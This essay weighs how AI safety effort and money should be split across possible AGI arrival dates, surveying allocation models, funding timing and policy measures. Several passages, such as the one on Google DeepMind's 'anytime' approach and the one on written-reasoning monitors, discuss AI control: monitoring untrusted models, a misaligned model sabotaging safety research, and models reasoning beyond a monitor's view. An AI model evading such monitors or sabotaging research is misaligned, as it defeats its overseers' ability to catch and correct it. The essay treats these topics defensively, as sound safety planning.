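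The note names extreme concentration of power as the main reason the future is worth less if AGI comes early. But that factor improves by only 5% between 2027 and 2035 on Taylor's figures and by 8% on MacAskill's, while the two rows on values and reflection together improve by 25% and 47%. If those two rows were the same at every date, the advantage of 2035 over 2027 would shrink to about 4% for Taylor and 6% for MacAskill. Most of the advantage therefore comes from the factors that are hardest to estimate. Taylor calls the numbers in both rows illegible guesses, and MacAskill is particularly unsure about reflection.

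Taylor and MacAskill first expected later futures to be better, but changed their minds when they considered China's growing influence. They warn that a slightly different model, or making the estimates "on a different day", could easily put 2027 first. They see the main lesson as conceptual, which is that planners should count the value of the future as well as the reduction in risk. Their standard for a good future is also unusually demanding. A minister who aims to keep citizens alive and free may value all three surviving futures about equally, and would then have little reason to adjust for differences in their value.

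### Different advice for workers and funders

Forethought concludes that work on preventing takeover probably has the most leverage if AGI is two to ten years away. Experienced researchers and policy-makers who can start immediately should focus on the near end of that range. If AGI comes soon, people who already understand the problem will be in short supply, and Taylor and MacAskill find it plausible that such people can reduce risk by enough to outweigh the lower value of the future.

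Funders should aim closer to 2035. It is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well before 2028, because new organisations need time to hire and train people. A later, slower takeoff might also give funders a long period to pay for human-level AI researchers that remain under control. A funder could add thousands of these at once, all equally skilled, without recruiting them.

The advice changes again for people trying to improve the future after AGI arrives, for example by preventing coups. Their work matters only if humanity avoids an AI takeover, which is more likely if AGI comes late. Society will have learned more by then, and if takeoff is slower, people can use weaker AI systems that they trust to monitor stronger ones. However, today's models may be easier to align with human values than their successors, because they learn from human writing. Taylor and MacAskill still expect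 less takeover risk later, and tentatively advise people doing this work to focus on AGI arriving around 2045.

### What a long lead time costs

A project that takes years loses its value if AGI arrives before it is finished. The book project that Ord discusses in Forethought, for example, keeps 80% of its expected value if there is a one-in-five chance of transformative AI within five years.

The same calculation works with the 30/25/45 mixture. Work that pays off at the end of 2029 keeps 70% of its value, and work that pays off at the end of 2039 keeps 45%. Before allowing for timelines, the slower project therefore has to be about 1.6 times as valuable as the quicker one to be the better choice. Many slow projects easily exceed that ratio.

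Each year of waiting loses much more value before 2030 than it would afterwards. To make up for the 30% chance of arrival by the end of 2029, a project has to become roughly 12% more valuable for each year it takes. If AGI has still not arrived by 2030, the required rate falls to about 4.5% a year during the 2030s. A movement that reliably grows by 10% a year would fall slightly short of the first rate but comfortably exceed the second.

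Two corrections make slow projects look worse. First, the late window includes futures in which AGI never arrives, and a project that helps only with AGI achieves nothing in those futures. If they account for 10 of the 45 percentage points, the quicker project keeps 60% of its value and the slower one 35%, and the required ratio rises to 1.7. Second, leverage may fall as the field grows. Ord thinks safety and governance are likely to be more neglected now than later, and that this sometimes matters more than the chance of finishing too late. If a book has an 80% chance of coming out in time but twice as many people are working on its subject by then, it could keep only 40% of its value.

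Even so, Ord guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to pay off, it will still be the best about half the time after allowing for timelines. It is not unusual for a person's best option to be several times as good as their second best, so it can stay ahead even after a large discount. He once thought it was too late to write another book after *The Precipice*, but now thinks he gave that argument too much weight.

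### A worked division of effort

Suppose each doubling of effort aimed at a window adds the same benefit, as in Cotton-Barratt's model, and that effort aimed at one window is useless in the others. Call the probability of a window p, its leverage L and the share of effort it receives x. The planner wants to maximise the sum over the three windows of:

p × L × ln(x)

An extra unit of effort in a window is worth p × L / x. If that figure is higher in one window than in another, the planner can do better by moving effort there. The best division makes it equal everywhere, so each window's share is proportional to its probability times its leverage. With illustrative leverages of 2, 1.5 and 1, the calculation is:

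| Window | Probability | Leverage | Product | Share of effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 30% | 2 | 0.60 | 42% |
| Middle | 25% | 1.5 | 0.375 | 26% |
| Late or never | 45% | 1 | 0.45 | 32% |

Leverage here means the benefit from doubling the effort in a window. Doubling the leverage of early arrival less than doubles its share of everyone's combined effort, because returns diminish as effort moves there. A planner who chose a leverage of 2 because few people are preparing for early arrival would count neglect twice, since dividing by x already accounts for it.

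The next table changes the leverages or the probabilities. Its second and third rows assume that work reduces takeover risk equally in every window. They take the value of the future in each window from Taylor and MacAskill's four factors, using 2027, 2035 and 2045 to represent the three windows.

| Assumptions | Early | Middle | Late or never |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal leverage | 30% | 25% | 45% |
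| Taylor's values of the future | 31% | 34% | 35% |
| MacAskill's values of the future | 27% | 35% | 39% |
| Leverage of 1, 1.5 and 2 | 19% | 24% | 57% |
| Leverage of 2, 1.5 and 1, Kokotajlo's probabilities | 73% | 21% | 6% |
| Leverage of 2, 1.5 and 1, LEAP experts' probabilities | 9% | 20% | 71% |

Disagreement about the arrival date changes the division far more than Forethought's estimates do, but moderate mistakes in the division do little harm. If 42/26/32 is the right division, dividing the budget in proportion to the probabilities is only as bad as losing 4% of it. Putting 90% into early arrival and 5% into each of the other windows is as bad as losing half the budget.

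The best division of effort depends on how quickly returns diminish. Cotton-Barratt warned that the results of his models depended quite a bit on the logarithm. If benefits rose with the square root of effort instead, the shares in the main example would be 51%, 20% and 29%. If returns didn't diminish at all, the whole budget should go to early arrival, because its product is the largest. Projects that need a minimum budget to succeed don't fit either pattern, and planners have to consider them one at a time.

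### When work helps in more than one window

Very little safety work is useful in only one window. Taylor and MacAskill note that research aimed at early arrival also builds a community of researchers who can turn to other problems if AGI comes later. Suppose that a tenth of the effort aimed at early arrival carries over to the middle window and another tenth to the late window, and nothing carries over in the other direction. The best share for early arrival then rises from 42% to 53%. If a fifth carries over to each, the early share rises to 70%, leaving 12% for the middle window and 18% for late arrival.

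The effect is so large because the same work counts up to three times. It also depends on the assumption that carried-over work can fully replace work designed for later. A set of tests for today's models may still be useful in 2040, but no number of such tests can replace a treaty or a new research field. Planners should therefore ask what would be missing in the later window if all their work were aimed at early arrival.

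Carry-over can also be negative. Cotton-Barratt gives the example of people announcing that AI will definitely arrive in five years. If it takes 25, the public will have stopped listening long before then. If a tenth of the effort aimed at early arrival did this kind of harm in each later window, the best share of effort for early arrival would fall to 35%. Ord worries about similar damage, and advises people who take late arrival seriously to be less willing to compromise their values to please the current leaders of companies and governments.

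Some work has to be ready whenever AGI arrives, and a company building AGI cannot leave preparation for early arrival to others. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) treats very capable AI before the end of the decade as plausible and concludes that developers need an "anytime" approach, one they could put in place if that happens.

### What to do now and what to leave for later

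Some of the 32% of effort aimed at late arrival should wait, for reasons Ord gave in a 2014 essay on the timing of labour. People are "nearsighted" about distant threats, so they may study the wrong risk, solve a problem that others would have solved anyway, or struggle with something that later tools will make easy. He thought it quite plausible that specific research done too soon was worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later.

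Other work is worth more if it happens sooner. Changing a movement's direction helps more before it has gone far the wrong way. Training is useful for more years if it comes early in a career, and an hour spent recruiting could produce a hundred hours of work later. Some research also needs an early start because its steps have to be done in order, though Ord was least sure how much this mattered. He advised spending the following decade mostly on direction, skills and growth, and leaving most research on specific risks until later.

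That decade has passed. When Ord wrote, the median survey estimate for human-level AI was 25 to 35 years away. The mixture now gives a 30% chance of arrival within about three years. For early arrival, nearsightedness is no longer much of a reason to wait, because the leading companies and their methods are already known. Ord's advice still applies to the part of the budget aimed at the 2040s, which should go more to people, institutions and basic research than to detailed work on systems nobody can yet describe. He added a note to the essay accepting Cotton-Barratt's argument that some earlier research is a worthwhile hedge.

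### When to spend the money

Money is easier to save than working hours, so a funder also has to decide how quickly to spend. Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, model a single funder who controls all the effective altruism movement's money for AI risk. Each year the funder buys some research and some influence over AI developers, and invests the rest. Both purchases improve preparedness, which raises the chance of success along an S-shaped curve. A computer searches for the spending schedule that maximises:

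∫ Q(t) × p(t) × e^(−dt) dt

Here Q(t) is the chance of success if AGI arrives at time t, p(t) is how likely it is to arrive then, and d is a discount of 2% a year for the risk that some other disaster makes the work useless.

A funder whose median arrival date was 2030 did best by spending around 25–35% of its capital each year until then. With a median of 2050, the best rate was roughly 5–15%. Cook and Corlouer estimated that the movement was spending at most 3%. The best schedule did 12–39% better than spending a steady 4% if the median was 2030, and 2–12% better if it was 2050.

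In the model, the best strategy is sometimes to spend quickly even if AGI is probably far off, because influence gets more expensive. Cook and Corlouer expect influence to lose half its value in under three years and eventually to cost 50 times as much as in 2015. If research is a poor substitute for influence, a funder should buy influence while it is still affordable. Saving for late arrival when AGI is probably near is less often the best strategy. It requires, among other things, a low chance of success now and a realistic prospect of raising it sharply in later decades.

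These percentages are weak evidence about 2026. The model has around 40 inputs, many of them guesses, and it handles research by outsiders poorly, which its developers consider its biggest weakness. One input was that the movement's money was growing by 20% a year. More than three-quarters of the increase since 2015 came from Sam Bankman-Fried's $17 billion fortune, and his exchange FTX collapsed soon afterwards. Slower growth lowered the recommended spending rate, but it was still higher than the movement's actual rate. A commenter on *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* found it counterintuitive that recommended spending peaked after AGI's most likely arrival date, and wondered whether this refuted the model.

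Later arguments for saving go further. In Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, MacAskill and Tom Davidson discuss investments that could plausibly grow 10 to 100 times as AI transforms the economy. They question whether philanthropists need to spend their money before AGI arrives, and make a case for spending most of it during the intelligence explosion, when it could pay for AI labour.

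*Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence* replies that other donors hold AI shares too. Suppose a donor could provide half of all philanthropic funding this year by giving $1 billion. If she waits until her money has grown tenfold, other donors may be giving $1 trillion a year, and her $10 billion will be about 1% of the total. If returns are logarithmic, her share of funding matters more than the dollar amount, so she would lose most of her impact by waiting. Her savings would also be useless if humans have lost control by the time she wants to spend them.

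CGD's *Putting the AI Windfall to Work* (2026) suggests that the AI boom could lead to $50–100 billion of philanthropic spending a year, across all causes, over the next few years. But organisations can't absorb money instantly. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* describes a funder that expected to give about $1 billion from its main partner to AI work in 2026 but was short of staff to find good projects. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* argues for building up organisations now, partly so that they can use larger sums later. That seems better than hoarding money or spending it all at once, because it gives funders something to spend their savings on later.

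### One person's choice and the community's portfolio

The 42/26/32 division is for a whole community. An individual should usually work where the community's existing effort falls furthest short of that division, rather than copy it. Suppose a community has 100 workers, with 60 preparing for early arrival, 25 for the middle window and 15 for late arrival. With the leverages in the main example, the next worker does three times as much good in the late window as in the early one. If ten people join, all ten should prepare for late arrival, even if each thinks early arrival has the highest product of probability and leverage. If the community were split 20/30/50, all ten should prepare for early arrival.

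For this reason, Cotton-Barratt advises against everyone choosing the scenario with the highest likelihood times leverage. They would all crowd into one window and use up its best opportunities. He recommends that people discuss the ideal portfolio together, then ask how the community departs from it and which gap they are well placed to fill. People's skills matter as well as how many work on each scenario. Delaney would have staff at AI companies and in key government posts concentrate on very early arrival and school pupils on later arrival, even if they all hold the same forecast.

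Cotton-Barratt also thinks most projects should have one main scenario in mind. A project meant to be vaguely useful whenever AGI arrives can miss the best opportunities, because people may notice them only when they picture a particular situation. A community can therefore hedge across scenarios even if most of its members each focus on one.

Ord distinguishes hedging against early arrival from betting on it. Hedging means giving early arrival somewhat more effort than its probability alone would justify, because the world will be least prepared then. He wants governments, academics and civil society to hedge more. But in January 2026, under *Propose a debate topic*, he described the effective altruism community's approach as "less of a hedge and more of a full-on bet". By March he was more cautious, writing in Forethought that there was a risk of such a bet but that the full portfolio was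 hard to know.

The allocation model gives a rough way to tell the two apart. Moving from 30% to 42% for early arrival is a hedge. If there is no carry-over between windows, putting 90% there would be right only if leverage were 21 times as high for early arrival as for the other two windows. Nobody in this debate has argued for a difference that large. But with substantial carry-over, a community could aim most of its work at early arrival and still be reasonably prepared for the 2040s. Checking whether Ord's complaint is fair would mean counting what people are working on and judging how much of it would still be useful if AGI came late. Delaney has suggested starting with the count.

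## Sorting safety measures by how much they depend on the date

Dividing effort between arrival windows does not settle which measures to pay for. A funder who aims 42% of a budget at early arrival still has to decide whether a testing laboratory, a licensing law or a doctoral programme belongs in that share. Four questions help to sort the candidates:

- How long will the measure take to have an effect, and would it be of any use half-finished?
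- Does it depend on today's AI methods, leading companies or governments?
- What would it achieve if AGI arrived early, in the 2030s, or later?
- Would it do harm in any of those cases?

A measure's lead time determines the earliest date at which it can help, and its dependence on present conditions determines the latest. Suppose a government needs until the end of 2029 to set up an inspection service for AI data centres. Under the 30/25/45 mixture, the service has a 70% chance of being ready before AGI. But suppose that by 2040 developers will be able to train dangerous models on hardware small enough to hide. The inspectors then help only if AGI arrives in the 2030s, which has a 25% chance. A planner who checked only the lead time would overestimate the chance that the service helps by almost a factor of three.

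### RAND's two categories

Sarma and colleagues at RAND sort policies into two groups. One group is investments that are robust across scenarios, which are worth making whether transformative AI arrives in 2030, in 2050 or through methods quite unlike today's. For governments, they list technical expertise, the ability to evaluate AI systems, ways to track capability trends, and forums for international coordination. They expect these investments to last because they build institutions and don't depend on a particular technical design.

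Timeline-contingent strategies make sense only for some arrival dates. Strict near-term safety requirements assume early arrival, while a wait-and-see approach to jobs assumes late arrival and gradual job losses. The RAND team warns that if AI automates a large part of office work at once, retraining may not be enough, because comparable new jobs may not appear in time. The team asks planners to state such assumptions openly and to arrange in advance to revisit them.

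A robust measure is valuable at every date but may not be ready for all of them. RAND's robust list includes a forum for international coordination, which will do little in the early window if governments need five years to start trusting it. Fist, Khan and colleagues' *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* is a similar list of American proposals, and the Centre for Future Generations' *AI Preparedness* offers European ones meant to suit different AI futures. The European list's most urgent actions include hiring AI experts into government at close to industry pay and creating a unified EU capital market. A ministry could start hiring within months, but a unified capital market needs legislation and then years of implementation, so it belongs in a plan for the 2030s.

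The table applies the four questions to nine measures. The entries are rough judgements, and each lead time is the time from the start of serious work to the first useful effect.

| Measure | Lead time | Depends on | Value if early | Value if middle | Value if late or never | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent evaluation capacity | 1–3 years | Access to companies' models | High | High | High | False reassurance from outdated tests |
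| Securing model weights | Months for basic steps, years for protection against states | A few companies holding the best models | High | High | Medium | Outsiders learn less about AI progress |
| Alignment research on current models | Months to 2 years | Today's AI methods | High | Medium | Low | False confidence if methods change |
| Foundational research | 5–15 years | Little | Very low | Medium | High | Little beyond the cost |
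| Training researchers | 1–6 years | Little | Low | High | High | Little beyond the cost |
| Liability law | 2–5 years | Proof of who caused the harm | Low | Medium | High | Discourages useful products |
| Licensing law | 1–5 years | Few developers and expensive training | Medium, if passed in time | Medium | Low or negative | Entrenches large companies |
| International treaty | 3–10 years | Cooperation between the US and China, and chips in large data centres | Low | High | Uncertain | Delays benefits and may leak secrets |
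| Biodefence and cyberdefence | Months to 10 years | Little | Medium | High | High | Little beyond the cost |

### Evaluation and security

Evaluation capacity scores best in the table, but only if funders pay for an organisation and not just a set of tests. Sarma and colleagues report that AI systems often reach the top score on leading benchmarks within two years of release, so tests bought today may be worthless by 2030, but the staff who wrote them can write new ones. The RAND team wants evaluators to keep some questions secret, add new ones every month and examine models before release. It also says the organisations already doing this work, such as METR and the British and American government institutes, lack the resources to keep up.

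People with very different expectations about AI support this kind of work. Three of the people behind *AI 2027* wrote *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Asterisk, 2025) with Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who expect AI to spread gradually, as electricity and the internet did. The *AI 2027* group's median forecasts for AI that can do virtually everything humans can ranged from 2030 to 2035. Narayanan and Kapoor expected people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least another 50 years. Both sides wanted developers to disclose their safety measures and independent auditors to test models during and after training. They also wanted legal protection for whistleblowers and outside researchers, and more technical expertise in government.

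Agreement among people with such different timelines is good evidence that a measure does not depend on the date. The agreement has held up better than the same essay's joint forecast that AI would probably still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. But it has led to little action. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan wrote that they had not yet seen concrete federal action on transparency, auditing or protection for safety researchers.

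Security is more complicated because some protections take longer than others. A model's weights are the numbers it has learned in training, and a thief who copies them has the model. A company can quickly reduce the number of people who can access the weights on their own, and have researchers work through software that it can lock down. Protecting the weights from a determined state takes much longer.

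In *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, a 2025 guest post on the AI Futures Project's blog, Marsh is unsure whether building data centres that secure would help. They would make theft far less likely, but poor security provides some transparency, because outsiders learn from leaks how far AI has progressed. Better security could make it easier for a company to hide an intelligence explosion. That danger is greatest if AGI comes early, which is also when stolen weights would matter most. A government could reduce the risk of concealment by requiring companies to let in official evaluators in return for help with security.

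Securing model weights loses some of its value over time. Kapoor and Narayanan think openly released models are only months behind the best private ones, so protecting a particular set of weights may delay rivals by only months. If AGI arrives in the early window, those months could cover the whole dangerous period. If AGI is decades away, rivals will build something equivalent to today's protected models long before then.

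### Google DeepMind's "anytime" approach

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* makes one of the fullest published arguments for concentrating on current models. The paper focuses on AI that matches the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks, and gives two reasons for being highly uncertain about when such AI will arrive.

Published forecasts disagree widely. Cotra's own median estimate moved 12 years earlier, to 2040, between 2020 and 2022. Davidson ignored the details of AI development, relied on broad historical comparisons, and calculated only an 8% chance of AGI arriving by 2036.

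The other reason is that forecasting technology is hard. The physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear power as "moonshine" days before Leo Szilard thought of the chain reaction. In 1960 the economist Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man could do. Google DeepMind also cites Armstrong and Sotala's mistaken finding that experts and non-experts make similar predictions, but the argument doesn't depend on it.

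The lab may need its safeguards at any time, so they have to fit the way companies already train and run models. It accepts that other approaches might offer stronger theoretical guarantees, but it prefers rougher methods that it can test now because it cannot be sure the others would be ready in time.

To prevent misuse, the company tests models for dangerous capabilities. If it finds any, it plans to secure the weights, restrict access to vetted users where necessary, monitor what users ask for, and have its own teams try to defeat these protections. Against misalignment, where an AI knowingly acts against its developer's intentions, it has two lines of defence. The first is to train the model well, with AI helping people judge work they could not assess alone. For example, two copies of a model might point out flaws in each other's answers to a human judge. For the second, the company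 assumes this training has failed and treats the model like an employee it does not trust, limiting its permissions and recording its actions. A monitor that uses little compute checks everything and passes suspicious cases to a more capable one.

Monitoring and restricted permissions are among the best preparations for early arrival, because a company can add them to an existing system and they work without anyone knowing the model's real goals. However, Google DeepMind expects AI to help align its successors, and these measures don't give a misaligned model a reason to do that job well. Its sabotage might also be hard to spot in original research.

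The lab thinks three kinds of slower research are worth funding but leaves them outside its main plan: mathematical theories of how agents behave, the basic science of deep learning, and formal methods for trying to prove that a system meets its specification. It also postpones work on superintelligence, AI that edits its own weights, and models whose goals shift as they learn during use.

Google DeepMind justifies the delay by assuming that AI capabilities will not jump sharply unless computing power or research effort also does. New dangers should then become visible before they are severe. But the assumption concerns the size of each step in capability, not how quickly the steps follow one another. If AI automates research, several steps could pass in the time a safety team needs to study one. The lab expects AI to speed up safety research as well, but admits it cannot predict whether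 other AI research will speed up more. METR's evidence that research at Anthropic is accelerating makes this the weakest part of the plan if AGI comes early.

If AGI comes late, the main risk is that AI will work differently by then. Google DeepMind's argument that current methods will survive covers about five years, to 2030. If progress stalls, Google DeepMind argues, its plan would fail without much harm, because the dangers would recede too. But if a new approach replaces today's, it will have to fundamentally rethink many of its plans.

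Somebody else therefore has to fund the slower research, though its lead time may shrink. Formal methods consist largely of proving things, and AI has become very good at that this year. But a proof of safety is only as useful as the description of safe behaviour that people write for it.

Training researchers complements work on current models because people can change subjects when the technology changes. A doctoral student who starts in 2027 will probably finish in the 2030s. An experienced engineer can retrain in a year or less, so training programmes should recruit engineers as well as students to have some chance of helping if AGI arrives early.

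### Resilience for a slow transition

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform society slowly, but their policy does not depend on that forecast being right. They reject cost-benefit analysis based on the estimated probability of an AI catastrophe, because there are no comparable past events and no reliable model. They also doubt that a compromise between central control of AI and wide availability will work. Central control might contain a superintelligence, but it would concentrate power in a few companies and governments. Wide availability would help people defend themselves against ordinary misuse, but it could release something nobody can control.

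They recommend policies that would still help, or at least do no harm, if the assumptions behind them were wrong. Their central idea is resilience, which means acting before harm occurs in order to limit the damage when it does. They put the measures into four groups and call three of them "no regret":

- protecting the foundations of democracy, such as a free press and fair labour markets;
- building the capacity to respond, through research on risks, transparency rules, expertise in government and international cooperation;
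- direct defences, such as early warning systems, incident reporting and help for defenders who want to use AI.

The remaining group includes open model releases and competition between regulators. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that these would help if AI is a normal technology but might make a superintelligence harder to control. They would pursue these measures cautiously and be ready to change course. A government can stop subsidising competition if the evidence changes, but it cannot recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded, so open releases of the most capable models require much more confidence that AGI is far off.

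Kapoor and Narayanan's 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute gives more detail on defence. They want experts to use AI to find security flaws in schools, hospitals, power grids and small government offices, and want rewards for reporting flaws to cover more than technology companies' products. Against biological attacks, they recommend better screening of orders for synthetic genetic material and tighter tracking of dangerous substances. They also want trusted experts to try to make dangerous compounds with AI's help, to find gaps in the defences.

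They point out that automated tools have for years found software flaws faster than any person could. These tools were freely available and helped defenders more than attackers. But in the early days of the internet, teenagers could for a time bring down leading websites. A similar period could do much more damage if AI is improving quickly throughout it.

Infrastructure operators are also adding new risks. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn in *Load-Bearing* that AI is becoming part of the core functions of American critical infrastructure faster than safeguards can keep up.

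Narayanan and Kapoor's slow timeline is no reason to delay these defences. They accept that an attacker can use a new capability without waiting for companies to reorganise around it. They also think that restricting access to dangerous capabilities gives defenders a few months at most. By their reasoning, hospitals and power grids must be ready within months of a capability appearing, even if its economic effects take decades.

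They are more sceptical of liability and licensing. Liability makes companies pay for harm their products cause, but the cause is often hard to prove, and fear of lawsuits can hold back useful technology. Court cases also take years, so in the early window liability would work mainly by making companies worry about future claims. A company that expects to build superintelligence first may not worry much.

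Under a licensing law, developers would need permission to build or release powerful AI. Narayanan and Kapoor object that malicious developers will ignore the requirement and that falling costs will put powerful models within reach of more people. Relying on a few approved models would also mean that a flaw in one could affect everybody, as when computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. These objections get stronger with time. A licensing law would work best now, while only a few companies can train the most capable models, but most legislatures have yet to pass one. An expiry date would reduce the harm the law could do if AGI comes late, because legislators would have to decide whether it still suited the industry.

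If Narayanan and Kapoor are wrong and transformative AI arrives in 2028, their programme will still have done some good. Screening could block one route to a pandemic, and better-defended power grids would be harder for anyone to attack. But most of the programme protects against people who misuse AI, and much less of it deals with AI that pursues its own goals. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project's critique of their view, argues that controlling AI without aligning it is not enough, and that society should prepare for risks that are not yet immediate. Resilience therefore belongs in a plan for early arrival, but it could not be the whole plan.

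Resilience has progressed slowly for political reasons. Kapoor and Narayanan explain that it needs legislation, money and cooperation from many organisations, whereas a president can restrict an AI company with a single order. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call resilience the most neglected defence and say it must become central. They have founded a research organisation, STABL, which will also collect evidence on whether AI can improve itself. Narayanan and Kapoor have acknowledged that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if it can.

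### Plans built for early arrival

The AI Futures Project expects superintelligence by about 2030 unless governments act. Its plan, *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, recommends that the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040. Thomas Larsen, who helped write the plan, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that development should take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year".

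*AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* summarises how this "Plan A" would work. Each country would regulate its own companies, and the others would verify the results. About 99% of the computing power that matters for AI is in large data centres that governments could declare to each other. The first verification equipment would cost less than $10 billion, and the system would add perhaps 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data centre. Each side would also need a way to undo the other's progress if the deal collapsed. Each might hold a switch that disables the other's new chips. Alternatively, the United States could build its new data centres in Mongolia and China could build its own in Canada, where the other side could destroy them with less risk of starting a world war.

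TIMEWELL's *AI 2040 forecast explained* reports that Plan A's own planners give it a 3–15% chance of happening and consider an all-out race between companies the most likely outcome, at 25–50%. Plan A's low probability is a reason to be careful about steps that take a lot of resources and help only if the whole deal succeeds, but some of the preparation takes few resources and is useful without the deal.

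Marsh's guest post, which most of the project's staff tentatively agreed with, describes several such steps. Congress would create a two-year joint committee on AGI that could compel AI companies to testify. The government would start a registry of advanced chips, recording where they are and who owns them. Intelligence agencies could begin without China's cooperation, because large data centres are easy to find and give off a lot of heat.

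Engineers would also develop equipment that lets a data centre run approved models but not train new ones. Without it, the only sure way to stop training is to unplug the chips, which would cost AI companies most of their revenue and make them fight any agreement. Fitting the equipment widely would take a few thousand trained installers and auditors.

These steps hold up fairly well if AGI comes later than the AI Futures Project expects. The committee would expire unless Congress renewed it. The registry is more valuable the earlier it starts, because each year adds more chips to find, and more of them come from China's own factories. Some of the steps still depend on the present state of the industry, though. If developers can train dangerous models in small data centres by the 2040s, a register of large ones will miss them. The conversion equipment relies on a clear difference between training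 a model and using it, which a system that keeps learning during use would blur.

The value of a treaty that restricts AI depends much more on the date. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains a full draft of one. It acknowledges that the United States could lose its lead, that inspections could leak sensitive information, and that industry and financial markets would bear costs, but argues that a race to superintelligence would be worse. If superintelligence would not arrive before 2050 even without a treaty, countries that adopted one in the 2030s would accept the same drawbacks for much less benefit.

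Planners should therefore treat preparing for a treaty and signing one as separate measures. Verification technology, trained inspectors and regular talks between Washington and Beijing are useful across most arrival dates, and they let governments sign a treaty quickly later. They also give governments a less demanding way to respond to the possibility that the AI Futures Project's forecast is right, without adopting it.

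### Measures that help now and backfire later

Export controls are the clearest example of a measure whose effect could reverse. Since 2022, the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. If AGI comes early, the controls deny China a significant amount of computing power. But they also give China a reason to build up its own chip industry, which, as Ord points out in Forethought, would have had 13 years to improve by 2035. He says the White House considered this danger when it drafted the controls but was focused on shorter timelines.

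Suppose the controls are worth 3 points if AGI comes early, nothing in the middle window, and −2 points if it comes late. Under the 30/25/45 mixture, the gains and losses cancel. Under Kokotajlo's probabilities from the earlier table, the controls are worth about 1.8 points, and under the LEAP experts' probabilities, about −1.5. The point values are invented, but they show how two people who agree about every effect of a policy could disagree about whether to have it.

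Nobody has shown that the controls have already backfired, and a government can adjust them to reduce the risk. Marsh is somewhat more hopeful about restricting the machines that make chips, since this slows a rival industry's growth. In the long run, though, it could push China to build those machines too. He prefers allowing exports of chips with built-in verification, which would keep some Chinese demand for American chips and make a later agreement easier to check.

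Warnings can also backfire, because a speaker who names a year loses credibility if it passes without AGI. Under the mixture, a prediction that AGI will arrive by the end of 2029 has a 70% chance of being wrong. Stating a 30% chance is safer, though some listeners will still treat it as a failed prediction if AGI hasn't arrived when 2030 comes. The AI Futures Project has put another year in the title of its new plan, this time as a target.

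Safety work tied to one kind of AI may stop being useful if developers switch to another kind, even if it applies to every leading model today. For example, many current models write out their reasoning in words, which a monitor can check for signs of bad intentions. This would not work on models that reason without words. Ord notes that 2035 is nine years away and that there were no large language models nine years ago.

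Such work is still among the best preparation for early arrival, but it becomes harmful if people keep relying on it after it stops working. For example, a law requiring companies to monitor written reasoning could keep reassuring regulators after the monitoring had stopped detecting anything. Legislators can avoid this by requiring companies to show that they can detect dangerous behaviour and leaving the method to technical standards that regulators review every year or two.

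### When preparation finishes too late

People who expect AGI within a year or two pose the strongest challenge to RAND's robust category. Most new institutions would not be ready by then, so investments in them would be robust only if AGI arrives later. Sarma and colleagues concede this but argue that it is a reason to start now with the quickest measures.

Under the mixture, opening an institution at the end of 2028 instead of 2029 raises its chance of being ready before AGI from 70% to about 80%. Someone who accepts Kokotajlo's forecast would give the later opening only a 35% chance of coming before AGI and should put much more of the money into measures that work within months.

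There are enough of these measures to make a serious programme. AI companies can restrict access to weights, monitor the AI systems their own staff use and let existing evaluators test unreleased models. Hospitals and utilities can start using AI to find and fix their security flaws. Even hiring can be quick. Marsh points out that the American government already has the power to appoint experts directly or borrow them from universities and non-profits, although low pay and demands for political loyalty could put good candidates off.

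New institutions can also start useful work before they are fully built. A testing institute could begin with a dozen borrowed experts and access to one company's models, then add permanent staff, secure computers and a legal mandate. If AGI arrived after a year, this institute would already have done some testing, while one that spent its first two years on legislation and recruitment would have done none.

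## Setting the signals that change the plan

The right date to change a plan depends on when AGI will arrive, which is unknown, so planners can use triggers instead of dates. A trigger is an observation, named in advance, that makes planners review or change the plan. A testing institute that starts with a dozen borrowed experts could use one to decide when to expand, and a funder with a crash programme on standby could use one to decide when to start it.

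People who disagree about when AI will gain a dangerous ability can still agree on what should trigger restrictions. Suppose one legislator thinks AI will be able to guide a novice through building a biological weapon within a year, and another thinks it never will. Both can vote for a law that restricts any model with that ability. The first expects the restrictions to apply soon, and the second expects the law to require little beyond some testing. Holden Karnofsky, who helped METR develop this approach in 2023, makes this argument in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024).

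### If-then commitments

In an if-then commitment, a developer promises to have certain protections in place if a model has a certain capability, and to delay releasing or developing the model if those protections aren't ready. Karnofsky's main example is a model that could advise a terrorist on chemical or biological weapons. He imagines someone with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise. The commitment applies if the model's advice would give that person a substantial chance of success, say more than 10%. The developer may then release the model only in forms that reliably stop determined users from getting such advice. It must also store the weights where terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain them. A developer that can't do both shouldn't even keep the model.

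Researchers can't directly test whether a model helps people make weapons, because the experiment would involve making them. They can ask volunteers to do similar laboratory work on something harmless, with and without the model's help, but this is slow and expensive. Most testers use written questions that are easier than the real task. A model that does badly on them probably can't replace an expert, but a good score is much weaker evidence that it can. Testers can also underestimate a model that would do better with different prompts, more training or extra tools. Karnofsky therefore suggests leaving a buffer by starting the protections when tests show that the capability is near.

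The developer still has to estimate how long the protections will take to build and how far AI will advance in the meantime, but it doesn't need to know when the capability will arrive. The estimate is easier than predicting an arrival date because it covers months or a few years, and recent trends bear on it directly.

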